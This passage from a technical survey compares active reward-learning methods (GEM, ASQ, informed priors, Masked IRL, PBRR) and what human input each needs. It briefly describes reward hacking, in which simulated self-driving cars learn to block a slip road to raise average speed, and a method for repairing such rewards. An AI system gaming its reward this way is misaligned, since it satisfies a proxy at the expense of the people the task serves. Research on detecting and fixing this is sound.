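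Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule and left expected information to future work. They trained three reward networks and chose the pairs on which their predictions varied most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice and slowed training, so they chose at random. The rule may not be the problem, because in the first and fourth rows of the table the predictions differ equally, by 0.4, and the information is also similar. More likely, three networks trained on overlapping samples of the same answers don't represent the full range of rewards that fit those answers.

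### GEM: questions after one demonstration

A very wide range of rewards can fit a single demonstration. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses AIRL to learn a first reward from one demonstration, then asks questions to correct it. The learner moves shapes around in a two-dimensional simulator. If the demonstration ends with a triangle between a circle and a square, the goal could be that left-to-right order, putting the triangle close to both, or just putting it close to the square.

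Their method, GEM, represents the goal as a graph that connects the pairs of objects whose relationship matters. A network scores each connected pair, and the reward is the average score. Each connection can also have one or both of two invariances. If only the distance between two objects matters, rotating one around the other shouldn't change the score. If only the direction matters, moving them further apart shouldn't change it. The method works as follows:

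1. AIRL learns a reward from the demonstration, with every pair of objects connected. This version doesn't train a separate policy. It uses the simulator to predict the result of each action and favours actions that lead to states where the shaping network h is high, since h approximates the value of a state.
2. GEM proposes one change, such as removing a connection or adding an invariance.
3. It retrains the reward to fit the change. If the proposal is that only distance matters, every stored arrangement must keep its reward when the program rotates the pair.
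4. It looks for an arrangement that has a high reward under the new version and a low one under the old, moves the objects there and asks whether the result is acceptable.
5. If the answer is yes, GEM keeps the change. If it is no, GEM undoes the change and stores the arrangement as a bad example, which must rank below the good ones from then on.

For example, GEM can test whether the square matters by moving it far away and asking, since the two versions of the reward predict opposite answers. With three objects, there are 124 possible combinations of connections and invariances, so it takes at least seven yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding the right one. With four objects, there are 15,624 combinations, which take at least 14 answers.

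AIRL's first reward failed in new environments because it fits only the states in the demonstration and is low elsewhere. With a simulated judge, GEM was the only method that succeeded on all eight tasks. Choosing the questions at random failed on every task, as did ReQueST, an earlier method for learning rewards from questions, even though it started from the same demonstration. Versions of GEM without the graph changes or without the invariances succeeded on only some tasks.

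Three people then judged a ninth task, answering 30 questions for each method. GEM learned a good reward within the 30 questions and did much better than ReQueST. It learned that the reward depended only on the distance between two circles. The 30 questions took about half an hour, mostly because the network had to retrain before each one.

One task and three people are little evidence that GEM works outside simulation. The method also needs every object's position, a simulator that predicts the result of each action, and a list of possible invariances. But it reduces the knowledge people must write by hand, since nobody had to write "close to" or "left of" as a formula.

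### ASQ: finding what the demonstrations neglected

Merker and colleagues look for gaps in the demonstrations themselves. Their May 2026 method, ASQ, builds on the observation that people keep a feature steady if they pay attention to it. If the cup's tilt hardly changes across ten demonstrations but its distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably paying attention to the tilt but not to the laptop.

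The range that counts as wide differs between features. ASQ therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to every subset of the features and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. If the observed variation is five times as likely for a neglected feature as for an attended one, the odds that the person neglected it are multiplied by five. A feature can also vary because nobody cares about it, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple.

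The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. The maximum-entropy model now gives each feature its own β. For laptop distance, β is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones, and for the other features it is the reverse. The robot therefore doesn't conclude that the laptop is unimportant just because the demonstrator was careless about that distance in the first set.

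But underspecified features don't always vary across demonstrations. If the laptop were always in a far corner, every demonstration would pass it at a similar distance, and ASQ could infer that people had been careful about it.

In simulation, ASQ started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and requested up to five more. Its requests recovered the reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features, although the advantage varied when two features were neglected. In a study with a real robot arm, twelve people gave three extra demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The score is the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, normalised by the range of rewards in the test set.

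| What the robot did before asking | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Asked for demonstrations only | −0.018 |
| Showed what it would currently do | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, and it came mostly from how the learner used the demonstrations. Without the separate β values, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When all three conditions used separate values, they no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature justifies the separate values because it gives the robot a reason to assume what the person was attending to. In this study the robot always named the correct feature, so the results don't show how well ASQ finds neglected features in people's own demonstrations.

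The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as possible. Workload didn't differ significantly between conditions. Five of the twelve people preferred the explanation, and five preferred seeing the robot's current behaviour, which gave them something concrete to fix.

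### Asking for choices instead

In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with preference queries. They choose each query by its expected information, using a formula from 2019 work by Bıyık and colleagues. The formula can fail if the learner starts from misleading demonstrations. If the demonstrators neglected the laptop, nearly all the likely reward functions may give it a weight close to zero. Each of those functions then gives about the same reward to two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop, so the formula assigns almost no expected information to a query comparing them.

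The new method therefore starts from corrected beliefs, called an *informed prior*. It first summarises what the demonstrations imply about the weights as a bell curve. It keeps this estimate for features that people handled consistently, treats every weight as equally plausible for features they neglected, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Some candidate rewards now penalise closeness to the laptop and others favour it, so the same question has a high expected value. The robot can also tell the person to focus on the uncertain feature, and it then treats the answer as depending only on that feature.

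The simulated experiments used a robot arm carrying either a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil. One or two of the four important features were neglected. Standard active learning used the same formula but started from the uncorrected beliefs. Averaged over 20 combinations, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a case with two features missing.

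When the method wrongly marks a feature as neglected, it discards good information from the demonstrations and has to learn the feature's weight again. When only one feature was neglected and people were told to focus on it, the score first rose and then fell as they answered more questions, because their answers revealed nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. With the uncorrected prior, explanations eventually led to worse results than no explanation.

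Twelve people then answered ten questions per task about simulated clips. The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it most. Explanations lowered people's workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm in the ASQ study (3.8 versus 31.7), though total workload was not significantly lower. Some people disliked focusing on one feature, and people's rankings of the conditions showed no significant preference for explanations.

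As in the ASQ study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. They also simulated the initial demonstrations, so nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on one person's demonstrations and answers.

In a final test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter, and the answers to its questions were simulated. After ten questions, the arm using the informed prior kept the knife away from the cat and the stove. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm using standard active learning carried the knife substantially closer to it than the arm using the informed prior. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods, including random questions, behaved similarly because so many of the available paths differed in blade direction.

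### Narrowing the reward with language

People can also say what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, gave a neural reward network a 19-number description of the scene, containing the positions of the gripper, the laptop, the table and a person, along with the gripper's orientation. Someone pairs each demonstration with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks which of the 19 numbers the instruction concerns. Training then adds a penalty:

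sum over the irrelevant numbers of |reward with that number changed at random − original reward|

When the instruction is only about the laptop, the penalty grows if changing the person's position alters the reward. The network therefore learns to ignore the person, which leaves it fewer accidental patterns to use. Deleting the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant worked badly, because a wrong deletion is permanent. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake.

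In simulation, an ordinary reward network, which received the instruction only as an extra input, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the masked one. The researchers then used 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot arm. The gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with the masked reward than with the ordinary network, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

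Vague instructions were harder. When the instruction was only "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and listed guesses about what the person was avoiding. The list contained the right instruction 76% of the time.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes a person can write a reward that is roughly right, and the learner only has to ask questions that reveal its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of self-driving cars joining a motorway. A reward for high average speed teaches them to block the slip road, because traffic on the motorway then moves freely.

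The PBRR method adds a learned correction to the written reward. In each round it trains a policy on the corrected reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a fixed reference policy, such as a copy of human driving. The comparisons are therefore likely to include any loophole the new policy has found.

Suppose the written reward gives 10 to blocking the slip road and 6 to merging, but people prefer merging. A correction could raise the reward for merging or lower the reward for blocking. PBRR favours lowering the reward for blocking, because raising the reward for merging could also reward the reference policy's own mistakes. Where the written reward already matches the person's preference, a penalty keeps the correction close to zero. PBRR weakens both constraints over time, in case the written reward is wrong in other ways.

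The researchers tested PBRR on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. Policies retrained on the repaired reward from different random starts also did well, a test that many learned rewards fail. Much longer training made the insulin policy worse.

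Like AIRL, PBRR uses a reward network to compare the current policy with a fixed source of behaviour. But in PBRR a judge decides each comparison, so the reference policy doesn't have to be good. PBRR even worked with a randomly initialised one.

The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and 6,241 for the pandemic. At five seconds each, the pandemic comparisons would take a person almost nine hours per round, and comparing two entire lockdown policies would take much longer than five seconds.

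### Where does the list of features come from?

The two 2026 methods of Merker and colleagues need very few answers, but they assume a linear reward and a list of candidate features, which AIRL was supposed to make unnecessary. The table compares what people have to do for each method with what someone has to supply beforehand.

| Method | Human input | Supplied beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 answers (robots) or 5,500 (games) | Screen images or the robot's measurements |
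| Netanyahu and colleagues | 1 demonstration and 30 answers | Object positions, two invariances, a simulator |
| Merker and colleagues, ASQ | Initial demonstrations and 3 more per task | 4 to 8 features, linear reward |
| Merker and colleagues, preference queries | Initial demonstrations and 10 answers per task | 4 to 8 features, linear reward |
| Hwang and colleagues | About 10 demonstrations per preference, with instructions | 19 measurements of the scene |
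| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round (simulated) | A written reward and a reference policy |

These numbers come from different tasks, so they don't measure exactly how much the list helps. But much of the saving probably comes from the list, because finding four weights is a far smaller problem than finding a function of a whole screen.

AIRL can replace a linear reward network with a deep one without changing the training loop. The informed prior can't easily do so, because it needs each weight to correspond to a known feature, and a deep network's weights don't. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Fu and colleagues also used a linear reward network for their simulated robots. But a linear reward can't represent the safe working distance that some people in the ASQ study had in mind, unless the feature includes the cut-off.

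Merker and colleagues reply that the list need not come from a designer, because a language model or earlier learning could supply it. Their experiments don't test this. The researchers wrote the list and a formula for each feature, and the language model only crossed items off. One of the formulas was poor because it measured the distance to the centre of the stove, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as far away.

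Masked IRL is a better test, because the language model works with raw measurements and the reward is a neural network. With clear instructions, the model kept every relevant measurement, and 79% of those it kept were relevant. With vague instructions, it missed 9% of the relevant measurements, and only 53% of those it kept were relevant. So a language model can narrow the inputs quite well when someone has said what they care about. If nobody mentions the laptop, this procedure gives the model no reason to keep the laptop's position. The model also started from only 19 well-chosen measurements, with every important object already located.

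The learner could first use feature traces to fill the list of features, then use preference queries to find their weights, though the problems with traces would remain. ASQ would also be slow for a long list because it checks every subset, and 8 features have 256 subsets while 20 have about a million.

Choosing questions by expected information won't reveal a feature that is missing from the list. If the laptop is not on the list, two paths that differ only in their distance from it get equal rewards whatever the weights, so a question about them is worth 0 bits and the learner won't ask it. Random questions would sometimes include such a pair. If people then chose the path away from the laptop nine times out of ten, their answers would show that something was missing. If the list may be incomplete, it might therefore help to ask some questions at random.
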